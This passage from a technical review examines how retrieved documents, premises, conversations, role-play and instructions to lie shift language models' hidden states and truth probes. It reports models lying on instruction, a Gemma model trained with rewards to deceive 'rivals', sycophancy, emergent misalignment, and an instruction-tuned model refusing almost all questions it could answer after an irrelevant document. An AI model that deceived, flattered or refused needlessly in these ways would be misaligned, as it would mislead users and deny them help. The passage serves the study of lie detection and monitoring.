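$$e(l)=\frac{z_{\text{patched}}-z_{\text{incorrect}}}{z_{\text{correct}}-z_{\text{incorrect}}}$$

Here each $z$ is the logit of the correct answer. A score of 1 means the patch restores the logit completely, and 0 means it has no effect. In LLaMA-2 13B, the average score was about 0 in early, middle and late layers. Mistral 7B averaged 0.32 on the questions that required specialist knowledge, but with a standard deviation of 0.96. StableLM-2 recovered almost fully at every layer, including the first. Marín considers that impossible for a valid patch, attributes it to a software problem and excludes the model. Marín concludes that no single layer controls the preference in the other two models,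 although a localised mechanism could have escaped the test.

The design as described should instead give a recovery of 1 at every layer. Both runs contain the same question, followed by a single token that differs. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the states over the question are identical in both runs. Copying the correct run's state at the appended token therefore removes the only difference between the runs, and everything after the patched layer must match the correct run. At the first layer, for example, the patch replaces the wrong word with the right one.

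By this reasoning, the StableLM-2 scores are closer to what we should expect, although some rose above 1. The scores near 0 need an explanation. The starting cosine of 1.00 is also odd, because two different tokens should have different vectors from the start. The sample answers in the paper are whole sentences, so the cosine might be 1.00 because the measured state came from a full stop that both answers share. Longer answers could also explain low recovery in early layers, but probably not near the last layer, where a patch almost replaces the output itself. Until someone resolves these problems, the null result is poor evidence about whether the preference has a single location.

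### Relevant and irrelevant documents

Applications often search for documents and add them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) compared three kinds of document. Relevant documents contain or support the correct answer, distracting ones cover a similar topic without supporting it, and random ones come from a search for another question. The distracting documents could mislead a model, but Yeh and Li did not plant false statements in them.

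In a two-dimensional plot of the final-layer states at the last token of the prompt, random documents moved the states far from their no-document positions, while relevant documents moved them only a little. The table shows how Gemma3-27B answered trivia questions that it could answer without any document.

| Version and document | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, relevant | 92.4% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
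| Base, distracting | 79.5% | 15.8% | 4.7% |
| Base, random | 89.4% | 6.8% | 3.8% |
| Instruction-tuned, relevant | 90.4% | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| Instruction-tuned, distracting | 8.5% | 29.7% | 61.8% |
| Instruction-tuned, random | 1.7% | 0.7% | 97.6% |

After a random document, the instruction-tuned model almost always declined to answer, although it knew the answer. The base model usually answered correctly, and its states barely moved. The other two instruction-tuned models gave the known answer more often, but still to only 34% and 39% of such questions. A large shift in the hidden state can therefore reflect a refusal, whether or not the model still has the fact. A refusal begins with different words from an answer, so the final state has to point in a different direction.

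One relevant document was enough to prevent most of this. When the prompt contained a relevant document and three random ones, the hidden states stayed close to those produced by the relevant document alone. The instruction-tuned Gemma answered 87.7% of these questions correctly, and 82.6% with three distracting documents in place of the random ones.

The difference in layers may explain why these shifts varied so much between documents while those Lou and colleagues found were nearly parallel. Lou and colleagues measured Llama-3.1-8B at layer 10 of 32. Yeh and Li also found that in the early layers of Llama4-17B, states with different documents overlapped and lay far from the states without a document. Random documents became distinguishable by layer 23, whereas relevant and distracting ones remained mixed until about layer 35. By layer 46, the states with relevant documents had moved close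 to those without any. Added text thus seems to shift the early states in a similar way regardless of its content, and the differences that depend on content develop in later layers.

Yeh and Li attribute the late convergence to a growing influence of the model's own knowledge, which they say limits what retrieved documents can contribute. For questions the model can already answer, a simpler explanation is that the document supports the answer the model would give without it, and the final states are similar because the predictions are the same.

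Questions that the model could not answer on its own are a better test. Relevant documents again moved the states only slightly, but with them the instruction-tuned Gemma answered 65.2% of these questions correctly, so a small visible shift can accompany a new answer. The plots show only the two directions in which the states vary most, and Guda found that such directions are nearly perpendicular to the predicted token's output vector. The plots could therefore miss the small rotation that replaces one answer with another, whether the document is correct or false.

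## How premises and surrounding text move truth probes

A hidden state can rotate because the model represents "Lyon" as the correct answer, because it is about to output "Lyon", or because the context is longer. A truth probe helps separate these cases by measuring the state along one direction, chosen to distinguish true statements from false ones. If a false premise raises the probe's score for "The capital of France is Lyon", the model may now represent the claim as true, but whether the score shows this depends on how researchers trained the probe.

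### Training a truth probe

To build a truth probe, researchers run statements labelled true or false through a model, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They record the hidden state at one layer and one token, often the full stop. Marks and Tegmark (2023) chose the full stop in *The Geometry of Truth* after a patching experiment. They gave Llama-2-13B a prompt ending in "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and copied in hidden states from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Copying the states at the end of the statement clearly affected whether the model answered "TRUE", as did copying those at the city's name and at the end of the prompt.

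The simplest probe uses the difference between the average state for true statements and the average for false ones:

$$\theta=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}},\qquad p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot x}}$$

Logistic regression has the same form, but it chooses the direction whose predictions best fit the labels. This can tilt the direction away from truth to avoid another feature that overlaps with truth. Marks and Tegmark found that the difference of means classified about as well and had more influence on the model's output.

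Researchers usually measure a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the order is always wrong. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked that probes don't themselves create the separation between true and false statements by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. Four kinds of probe then scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 in the trained model.

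An older method trains a probe without labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) answered each question both "Yes" and "No" and trained a probe to give the two versions probabilities that add up to 1 and are not both near 0.5. They also tested the method with misleading context, a series of wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most of their models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that a probe can still find the correct answer when the model's output is wrong. However, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) showed that such a probe can learn a different feature if truth isn't the most prominent one.

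### What else the score may follow

True statements also tend to be probable text. For statements placing a city in a country, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the log-probability that Llama-2-70B gave the statement. For negated statements, the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". Training a probe on both kinds of statement makes it harder for the probe to rely on probability.

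A probe can also respond to how closely two words are associated. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC was near 0, so the probes almost always ranked true negated statements below false ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

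von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three tests in which something other than truth favours the wrong answer. The table gives the AUROC in Llama 3.3 70B for two probes trained on simple facts, one with plain statements and one with the same statements in chat format.

| What favours the wrong answer | Example | Plain statements | Chat format |
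|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Earlier questions have wrong answers, which a scoring rule rewards | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| A character's belief | "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13" | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| An instruction | Only the wrong answer has the required square brackets | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Probability barely affected these probes, but compliance with an instruction nearly reversed them. If a conflict prompt makes "Lyon" the expected reply, a low score for "Paris" could therefore mean that "Paris" doesn't fit the prompt, even if the model still represents it as true. Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a probe on questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, labelling each answer by whether it was actually true. This probe scored 1.00 on all three tests.

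### Supporting, contradicting and irrelevant premises

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how a preceding premise changes a probe's score for a hypothesis. In one example, the question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premise is that December is in winter there, and the hypothesis is that the right answer is "December" or "June". The prompt marks each statement as "correct" or "incorrect", so the researchers can affirm or deny the same premise.

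They define the premise effect as $PE=p(h;q^+)-p(h)$, the score after an affirmed premise minus the score with no premise. The four error scores are multiples of this effect:

| Score | Premise | Formula | What a score of 0 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Random characters, $\tilde q$ | $\lvert p(h;\tilde q)-p(h)\rvert/\lvert PE\rvert$ | Gibberish has no effect |
| E2 | Unrelated statement, $q'$ | $\lvert p(h;q')-p(h)\rvert/\lvert PE\rvert$ | Unrelated text has no effect |
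| E3 | Denied premise, $q^-$ | $\max\{(p(h;q^-)-p(h))/PE,\;0\}$ | Denial never moves the score the same way as affirmation |
| E4 | Denied premise, $q^-$ | $\lvert p(h;q^-)-p(h;q^+)\rvert/\lvert PE\rvert$ | Affirming and denying have the same effect |

Suppose a hypothesis scores 0.5 alone and 0.8 after an affirmed premise, so $PE$ is 0.3. If random characters raise the hypothesis's score from 0.5 to 0.65, E1 is 0.5. If the denied premise raises the score from 0.5 to 0.6, E3 is 0.33 and E4 is 0.67. E3 and E4 always add up to at least 1 because they reflect opposite expectations. A low E3 fits a model that relies on what the prompt says about the premise, while a low E4 fits one that relies on its own knowledge of whether the premise is true.

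The next table shows average scores for logistic-regression probes on science questions in Llama-2-7B. Without a premise, the average over all answers was 0.50.

| Probe trained | Correct answer, premise affirmed | Correct answer, premise denied | Wrong answer, premise denied | Wrong answer, premise affirmed | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
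| With premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |

The probes respond sensibly to relevant premises, even when trained on examples without premises. Denying a true premise, which is the closest match to a conflict prompt, removes much of the support for the correct answer but on average still leaves it with more support than the wrong one.

The probes also respond to irrelevant text. For the probe trained without premises, random characters moved the score about as far as a real premise did. The error scores E1 and E2 ignore direction, so they count random jitter as well as systematic shifts. The model may also contribute to the problem. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on plain facts failed on negated versions for all six of their topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

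E4 is much higher than E3 in both rows, so the probes' outputs depend more on what the prompt asserts than on the model's own assessment of the premise. Schouten and colleagues compared OLMo-7B with its instruction-tuned version and found that this tendency was stronger in the tuned model's later layers. Instruction tuning may therefore make a model more likely to represent a statement in the prompt as true, even when the statement contradicts the model's knowledge.

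They also tested whether a premise's position along the probe direction affects the probe's score for the hypothesis. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, they shifted the states at the end of an affirmed premise towards "false", then applied the probe to the hypothesis. Hypotheses that followed from the premise scored lower, by at most about ten percentage points, and contradicted ones scored higher. The hypothesis comes later in the text, so attention must have carried the change forward. This is causal evidence that the direction plays some part in how the model connects statements. But the experiment measured probe scores, so it doesn't show how much the model's answer would change.

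### Why a falsehood might affect the next fact

Burns and colleagues had suggested that a model trained to imitate text should expect more falsehoods after reading one. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, used this idea to explain why truth directions exist. If true statements tend to appear together, and so do false ones, a model can predict later words better by tracking whether the text so far is true.

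Their artificial training data consists of two subject–answer pairs, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability $\rho$ both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random draws from a set $A$ of answers. A model that knows the facts but ignores the first pair should give the correct second answer a probability of

$$P(\text{correct})=\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{|A|}$$

With $\rho=0.8$ and 512 possible answers, this is about 0.80. Suppose the text begins "France, Rome, Japan". A model that notices the error should lower "Tokyo" to 1/512, or 0.2%. After "France, Paris, Japan", it should raise "Tokyo" to almost 1. With many possible answers, tracking truth lowers the average loss on the second answer by

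$$-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

This is 0.50 nats at $\rho=0.8$ but only 0.06 at $\rho=0.99$. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer at $\rho=0.99$, it memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a linear separation between true and false sequences appeared only after about 7,500.

A simplified version of the model, with fixed attention, shows how the separation can arise. Reading "France" adds "Paris" to the state and subtracts "France". Reading "Paris" does the reverse, so a true pair largely cancels out. After "France, Rome", four terms remain:

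$$-\text{France}+\text{Paris}+\text{Italy}-\text{Rome}$$

If the terms each have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the squared length of this sum is 4, compared with 0 for the true pair. As with entropy neurons, the extra length shrinks the differences between logits after normalisation, so the model is less sure of "Tokyo". The leftover "Paris" also ties with "Tokyo" for the highest logit. In this model, the falsehood leaves the known answer about France in the state and reduces confidence in the next fact.

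The same arithmetic doesn't explain why a model would repeat the false answer. If the next subject is "France" again, the model adds "Paris" a second time and still subtracts "Rome", so it would need another process, such as copying, to answer "Rome". The mechanism also depends on a longer state, but Zhang and Lin found almost no sign of one in misled models.

Ravfogel and colleagues checked that falsehoods cluster in real text by using news articles with a factuality label on every event. Two events from the same article were both labeled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence of clustering, because the label means that an event did not happen. An article that accurately reports two cancelled meetings would count as containing two falsehoods.

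Their more relevant test gave Llama-3-8B two true or two false sentences of the same kind, then asked which language a person speaks. The correct language was 4.55 times less probable after the false sentences. That fits the co-occurrence explanation, but the model could also have learned a pattern of wrong answers from the examples, as GPT-J did with false labels. Adding the difference between average true and false states at layer 11 tended to raise the correct answer's probability after both true and false sentences. This doesn't establish that the false sentences had lowered the probability by moving the state along that direction.

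### Rotation between prompts with and without context

The experiments so far mostly treat the truth direction as fixed. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, asked whether context changes the direction itself. They told four models to support or refute a statement, with and without a passage, and recorded the state just before the first word of the reply. Subtracting the state for the false reply from the state for the true one gives a truth vector $v$. They then measured the angle between the two versions:

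$$\theta=\arccos\frac{v_{\text{context}}\cdot v_{\text{no context}}}{|v_{\text{context}}|\,|v_{\text{no context}}|}$$

In the early layers, the two vectors were nearly at right angles. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, the angle between them began to fall around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. It fell later in the two smaller models, and it never reached zero. When the passage contradicted what a model had learned, the angle rose again in the later layers of every model except the smallest, SmolLM3-3B.

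Adarsh and colleagues also compared real passages with random text of the same length. The table shows how many degrees further the real passage rotated the vector in the final layer. Negative numbers mean the random text rotated it more.

| Model | Contradicting passage, against random words | Contradicting, against random Wikipedia text | Agreeing passage, against random words | Agreeing, against random Wikipedia text |
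|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.2 | 18.1 | 2.5 | −7.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 16.7 | 16.2 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −7.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2.1 | 4.9 | −2.6 | 1.7 |

In the two larger models, a contradiction has a much larger effect than adding text alone. Lou and colleagues found nearly parallel shifts for contradicting, agreeing and irrelevant passages, but they compared prompts with and without a passage. Here, both states in each subtraction come from prompts with the same passage, so any shift they share cancels out.

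Context also usually increased the distance between the states for true and false replies. In Llama's final layer, this distance was 1.34 times as large with an agreeing passage as with no passage, and 1.20 times as large with a contradicting one. In Mistral, the ratios were 1.02 and 0.98, so a contradiction doesn't reliably bring the two states closer.

However, these vectors may have little to do with truth. For a true statement, $v$ is the "support" state minus the "refute" state, and for a false statement it is the reverse. Swapping the label therefore reverses both vectors but leaves the angle and the length ratio unchanged, so the measurements would be identical even if every truth label were wrong. They show that a contradicting passage changes how the model represents the choice between supporting and refuting a claim, which could reflect a change in what it is preparing to write.

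### A changed direction or a moved statement

A probe's score can change in two ways when context is present. Let $w$ and $x$ be the probe direction and hidden state without context, and $w'$ and $x'$ the same quantities with context. Leaving out any constant term, the change in score is

$$w'\cdot x'-w\cdot x=w\cdot(x'-x)+(w'-w)\cdot x'$$

The first term on the right is the statement's movement along a fixed direction, and the second comes from replacing the probe. Freezing the original probe isolates the first term, while training a new probe for each context mixes the two. Schouten and colleagues' probes trained without premises measure the first term, whereas Adarsh and colleagues measure a change in direction.

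Retraining a probe for each prompt instead of using one frozen probe can reverse a conclusion. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of an instruction to lie to some users about a number in the prompt. Probes retrained for each variant, using only honest replies, had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the lying cases, while a single frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. On one variant, both probes classified honest cases perfectly, but on the same lies the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. In honest cases, the true answer and the requested answer are the same, so training on them can't determine which one the probe follows.

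A low score from a frozen probe doesn't show that the model has lost the information. In another of Jayabahu's tests, a probe trained on prompts that stated the number fell to 0.282 when Gemma-2-9B had to work the number out, while a new probe reached 1.000.

Nor does a large angle between two probes mean that they classify statements differently. Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the new probe direction almost perpendicular to the old one. Yet the old probe's accuracy fell sharply only at certain layers. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, explain how this can happen. Hidden states vary mostly along a few directions, and differences between probes along the others have little effect. Their alternative to the ordinary cosine weights each direction by how much the states vary along it,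 using the covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w,w')=\frac{w^\top\Sigma w'}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}\,\sqrt{w'^\top\Sigma w'}}$$

The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, as though they were nearly opposite. But if the states have variance 1 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second, weighting by these variances gives a cosine of 0.83. Across pairs of datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, the ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, and the weighted cosine explained 98%. Adarsh and colleagues report unweighted angles, so we can't tell from them whether a probe trained without context would fail when context is added.

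Format can also shift every score by a similar amount. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that moving statements from plain text to a chat format changed a probe's offset but not its direction. A lower score for "Paris" is therefore informative only when compared with the score for "Lyon" in the same prompt. In conversations, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that the scores from a probe frozen after the first turn moved with the answer that Qwen2.5-7B kept.

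### Answers that depend on a passage

Bao and colleagues tested whether probes trained on plain facts still work when the relevant information is in the prompt. They used Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, yes–no questions and article summaries, each with its source text. The probes distinguished right answers from wrong ones in all three tasks, generally more accurately when the prompt included worked examples.

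Wrong examples also had little effect on the probes. On MMLU questions without a passage, the probes performed almost identically whether the prompt contained five correct examples or two correct ones followed by three wrong ones. Bao and colleagues probed layer 12 of 32 and compare the result with Halawi and colleagues' finding that false examples have little effect in early layers. A probe nearer the output might therefore respond differently.

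In the questions with passages, the passage normally supports the correct answer, so a probe could succeed by following either the passage or facts the model already knew. The summaries are a better test of whether a probe follows the source text, since many of their details come from a particular article. But none of the three tasks systematically pairs a known answer with a passage that contradicts it. If a passage named Lyon as the capital of France, a probe that follows the passage would score "Lyon" above "Paris", while one that follows the model's prior knowledge would do the reverse.

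## Conversations, role-play and instructions to answer falsely

A conversation can reverse a truth probe's scores, although a few wrong examples barely affected the probes that Bao and colleagues tested. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish factual from non-factual answers and applied it at successive points in several conversations. On questions about the conversation's topic, the probe eventually scored false answers as more factual than true ones.

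The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Every question had a yes-or-no answer. They appended "Yes" in one run and "No" in another, and recorded the hidden state as the model processed that word. This let them score both answers, including the one the model would not have given.

### The margin score and opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues summarise the probe's output in a margin score. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the factual and non-factual answers, then

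$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\big[\phi(q_i,a_i^+)-\phi(q_i,a_i^-)\big]$$

A question whose factual answer scores 3 and whose non-factual answer scores −2 adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3. The margin doesn't change if a general effect of chat format lowers both scores equally. But a few large reversals can make the margin negative even if the probe still scores the factual answer higher on most questions.

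The first experiment used a short conversation about "opposite day", in which the user asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model agrees, then answers two questions falsely, saying for instance that the Earth is larger than the sun. A probe trained without any context separated true from false answers cleanly at the start of the conversation. It did much worse after the user's request, and after the two false answers it ranked false answers above true ones. A similar probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed.

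Lampinen and colleagues suspected that these probes had learned to detect the answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. For the remaining experiments, they added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data, still labeled by factual correctness. A probe that detected only the expected answer would get half of its training examples wrong.

### Conversations that reverse the probe

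The longer tests used two scripts. One is part of a published conversation about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras, which some Indian traditions describe as energy centres in the body, and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma wrote neither script, but the researchers replayed both as though the model's lines were Gemma's own. The table shows how often Gemma then answered correctly.

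| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After consciousness script | After chakras script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so 0% on the chakra questions is a systematic reversal, including on every question that Gemma had answered correctly without context. The consciousness results are harder to interpret because the right answer to a question such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences) is disputed.

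The probe followed the same pattern. Its margin became negative for questions about each conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for general facts. The reversal appeared around layers 24 to 26, where the probe first became reliable, and continued through the later layers. The stability on general facts is slightly less impressive because Lampinen and colleagues chose the probe's layer partly by how well it classified general facts in these same conversations.

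They also held the consciousness conversation live, repeating the user's side almost word for word while Gemma wrote its own replies, and the margin reversed in much the same way. In another script, two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as Gemma alternated between the two roles.

Stories had much less effect than conversations. The margin hardly changed after Gemma's side of the prompt told a story about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma moved it somewhat more. This suggests that a claim has more effect when the model appears to have made it in its own voice. The stories and conversations also differ in wording and detail, so framing may not be the only cause.

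The 12B version of Gemma 3 reversed somewhat less strongly, and the 4B version changed little, perhaps because it makes less use of a long context. Qwen3-14B reversed on opposite day, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly without context, so it gave no reliable baseline for testing the longer script.

The researchers partly undid the reversal by adding a correction to the end of the chakras script. In it, the user asks the model to review its replies and the model criticises them. The margin for chakra questions moved substantially back towards the correct answers but stayed negative. The margin for general facts fell, but Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly, so a smaller margin doesn't always mean worse answers.

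### Steering with opposite effects

The hidden states in these experiments come from after the answer, so they can't have caused it. To test causation, Lampinen and colleagues used a different direction, which predicts from the last token before the reply whether the answer will be "Yes" or "No". With no context, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to the chakra questions, but after the chakras script it made "No" more likely. On the consciousness questions, adding the direction had similar effects before and after the conversation.

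A steering vector that works on clean prompts can therefore push a model the wrong way later in a conversation. But this doesn't show that the factuality direction influences the answers, since the two directions come from different token positions.

### Instructions to deceive

An instruction to answer falsely is a simpler case than a long conversation, because it specifies how the answer should relate to the truth. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) had models label statements "True" or "False" under three instructions: a neutral one to give only a label, a truthful one to be honest and assess the statement correctly, and a deceptive one to be dishonest and assess the statement incorrectly. The table gives the share of labels that matched the facts for simple affirmative statements.

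| Model | Neutral | Truthful | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.1% | 10.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 97.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96.1% | 95.0% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.0% | 93.6% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.2% | 99.5% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.6% | 97.1% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.0% | 96.1% | 92.2% |

Long and colleagues conclude that all the models readily follow the deceptive instruction, but only Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B consistently reversed their answers. Mistral-7B mostly continued to answer truthfully. The internal analysis covers only Llama and Gemma.

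For that analysis, they trained linear probes on each layer's state just before the reply. These probes predict the label the model was instructed to give, which under the deceptive instruction is always the opposite of the truth. In Llama, one kind of probe at layer 15 was 80.0% accurate under the truthful instruction, 84.9% under the neutral one and 80.4% under the deceptive one.

Reversing the predictions of the deceptive-condition probe would turn it into a truth probe with the same accuracy, so the result is good evidence that a deceptive instruction doesn't remove the information needed to tell true statements from false ones. The result can't show whether the state represents "this statement is false" or "the reply should be True", because the two always occur together in that condition.

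Long and colleagues go further and suggest that the factual signal stays intact while later layers switch the output word. As evidence, they say that one boundary in a middle layer predicts the instructed label under all three instructions, but they trained a separate probe for each instruction. Training a probe under the truthful instruction and testing it under the deceptive one would be more informative. The probe would predict the instructed label if it followed the planned answer, and the opposite label if it followed truth.

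### Features that respond to deception

Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, which is rarely true of a single entry in the original state. If $f(x)$ lists how active each feature is, the autoencoder reconstructs the state as

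$$x\approx W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned in training. They averaged the feature activities over a whole dataset for each instruction and compared the averages. One of their measures is overlap, the number of features active under both instructions divided by the number active under at least one.

The truthful and neutral instructions produced similar features in Llama, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 and an overlap above 0.80 at every layer. For the truthful and deceptive instructions, both measures fell sharply around layers 10 to 16. Some individual features turned almost fully on or off depending on the instruction. For example, one at layer 16 was active almost only under the truthful instruction.

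Long and colleagues interpret this as a reorientation of the model's truth representation. A simpler explanation is that the features respond to the instruction itself. The averages combine true and false statements, so they mostly reflect what the statements under one instruction share, including the words "dishonest" and "deceptive" in the prompt. A control prompt could test this by describing the assistant as dishonest but asking for a correct assessment. The study has no such control, and Long and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no causal interventions.

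### Where the false answer forms

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) gives an example of a lie forming before the reply begins. When the prompt tells Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about the capital of Australia, the logit lens shows parts of the lie in intermediate layers at the formatting tokens between the question and the reply. These tokens only mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's, but later positions can use what the model computes there.

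Some of the attention heads involved in instructed lying may also contribute to sycophancy. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applied activation patching to one head at a time, using one set of questions for instructed lies and another for agreement with a mistaken user. In three models of up to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between heads' effects in the two settings ranged from 0.49 to 0.93. Part of this correlation could come from heads that help produce any answer, true or false.

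### Reading the truth while the model lies

When a model lies, one probe can give reversed answers even though another can still recover the truth perfectly from the model's internal representations. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to report a binary value truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals, and the model lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on the rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, labelled by the true value, scored 1.000.

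For rivals, the truth and the required answer are always opposites, so the first figure, a score of 0.006 for truth, is also a score of 0.994 for the required answer. The low score for truth therefore doesn't show that the probe failed completely, since honest cases again left open whether it would track the truth or the required answer.

The recovered truth may simply be copied from the prompt, which states the value. This is less likely in Jayabahu's test where Gemma had to work out the value, because a new probe succeeded only after layer 16. However, no model lied reliably in that test.

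Jayabahu then tried steering the reward-trained Gemma along the direction that had accurately predicted the truth. At the layers and strengths tested, this made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. The model must use the true value somewhere, because it couldn't consistently state the opposite without that value. The result suggests that later layers may not rely on the direction a probe finds.

Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary truths also failed when the prompt asked Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be a dishonest person, with an average AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the datasets together scored high. But in the dishonest-person data, Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie because it breaks the user's expectation, so a high score there doesn't show that the probe follows truth in the ordinary sense.

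These results limit what the chakras experiment can show. That probe learned from opposite day to separate the truth from one kind of expected answer, but it might still track the answers expected of a spiritual teacher. Lampinen and colleagues did not train a new probe on answers given after the chakras script, so the reversal doesn't establish that the truth could no longer be read from the model's representations.

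### What a historical character believed

Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested whether a model internally represents a false claim as true when it plays someone who would have believed it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, they had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie. For each figure, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed, such as a claim that light travels through an invisible aether, and another 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Because both sets are false, a difference in how the model represents them should reflect the character's views more than the facts.

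They measured what they call the protection gap:

$$\text{gap}=\Delta_{\text{believed}}-\Delta_{\text{rejected}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the average change in the truth probe's score when the model takes on the role. A detailed system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) produced a gap of 0.86 at layer 56. The gap was positive for all 15 characters, but the scores of the claims they believed didn't move into the range of true statements. At layer 30, the role lowered the scores of every kind of statement, and the gap arises because the scores fell less for believed falsehoods (0.91) than for rejected ones (1.88).

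The model's behaviour changed far more. With the system prompt, it identified itself as the character in every test. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompting changes a model's output but has little effect on what it represents as true.

They also found a separate signal for endorsement. A second probe distinguished believed from rejected falsehoods with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth probe's, about the same as two random directions. The model can therefore represent whether a claim fits the period separately from whether it is true. This doesn't show that the role creates the endorsement signal, because a model may represent outdated theories differently from invented falsehoods even when it isn't playing a role.

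A control experiment also leaves some doubt about how much the gap depends on the particular character. Instead of naming the character, the researchers gave Llama a set of 32 questions and answers about the character's life, which produced a gap of 0.88 at layer 30. Facts about other characters produced a gap of 0.67, about three quarters as large, and neutral facts produced one of about 0.35. In Qwen3-8B, only facts about the right character produced a positive gap. The Llama comparison is less reliable because its truth probe, trained on plain text, performed at chance on chat-format statements between layers 24 and 30. The probe transferred well at layer 56, with an AUROC of 0.92.

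The probe can detect a larger change after fine-tuning. Training on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, can make a model malicious in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, this training raised Llama's scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. Training Llama on a character's replies raised scores for claims the character believed by only 0.05.

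When challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the misaligned model defended 56% of its false claims. The character-trained models defended 14.2% of the character's false beliefs, compared with 64.9% of true statements, and often backed down while staying in character. More intensive character training came closer to the misaligned model, with a rise of 0.124 and a defence rate of 62.3%. Role-play and a deeper change therefore seem to differ in degree, at least when training alters the weights.

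### True and false answers from the same character

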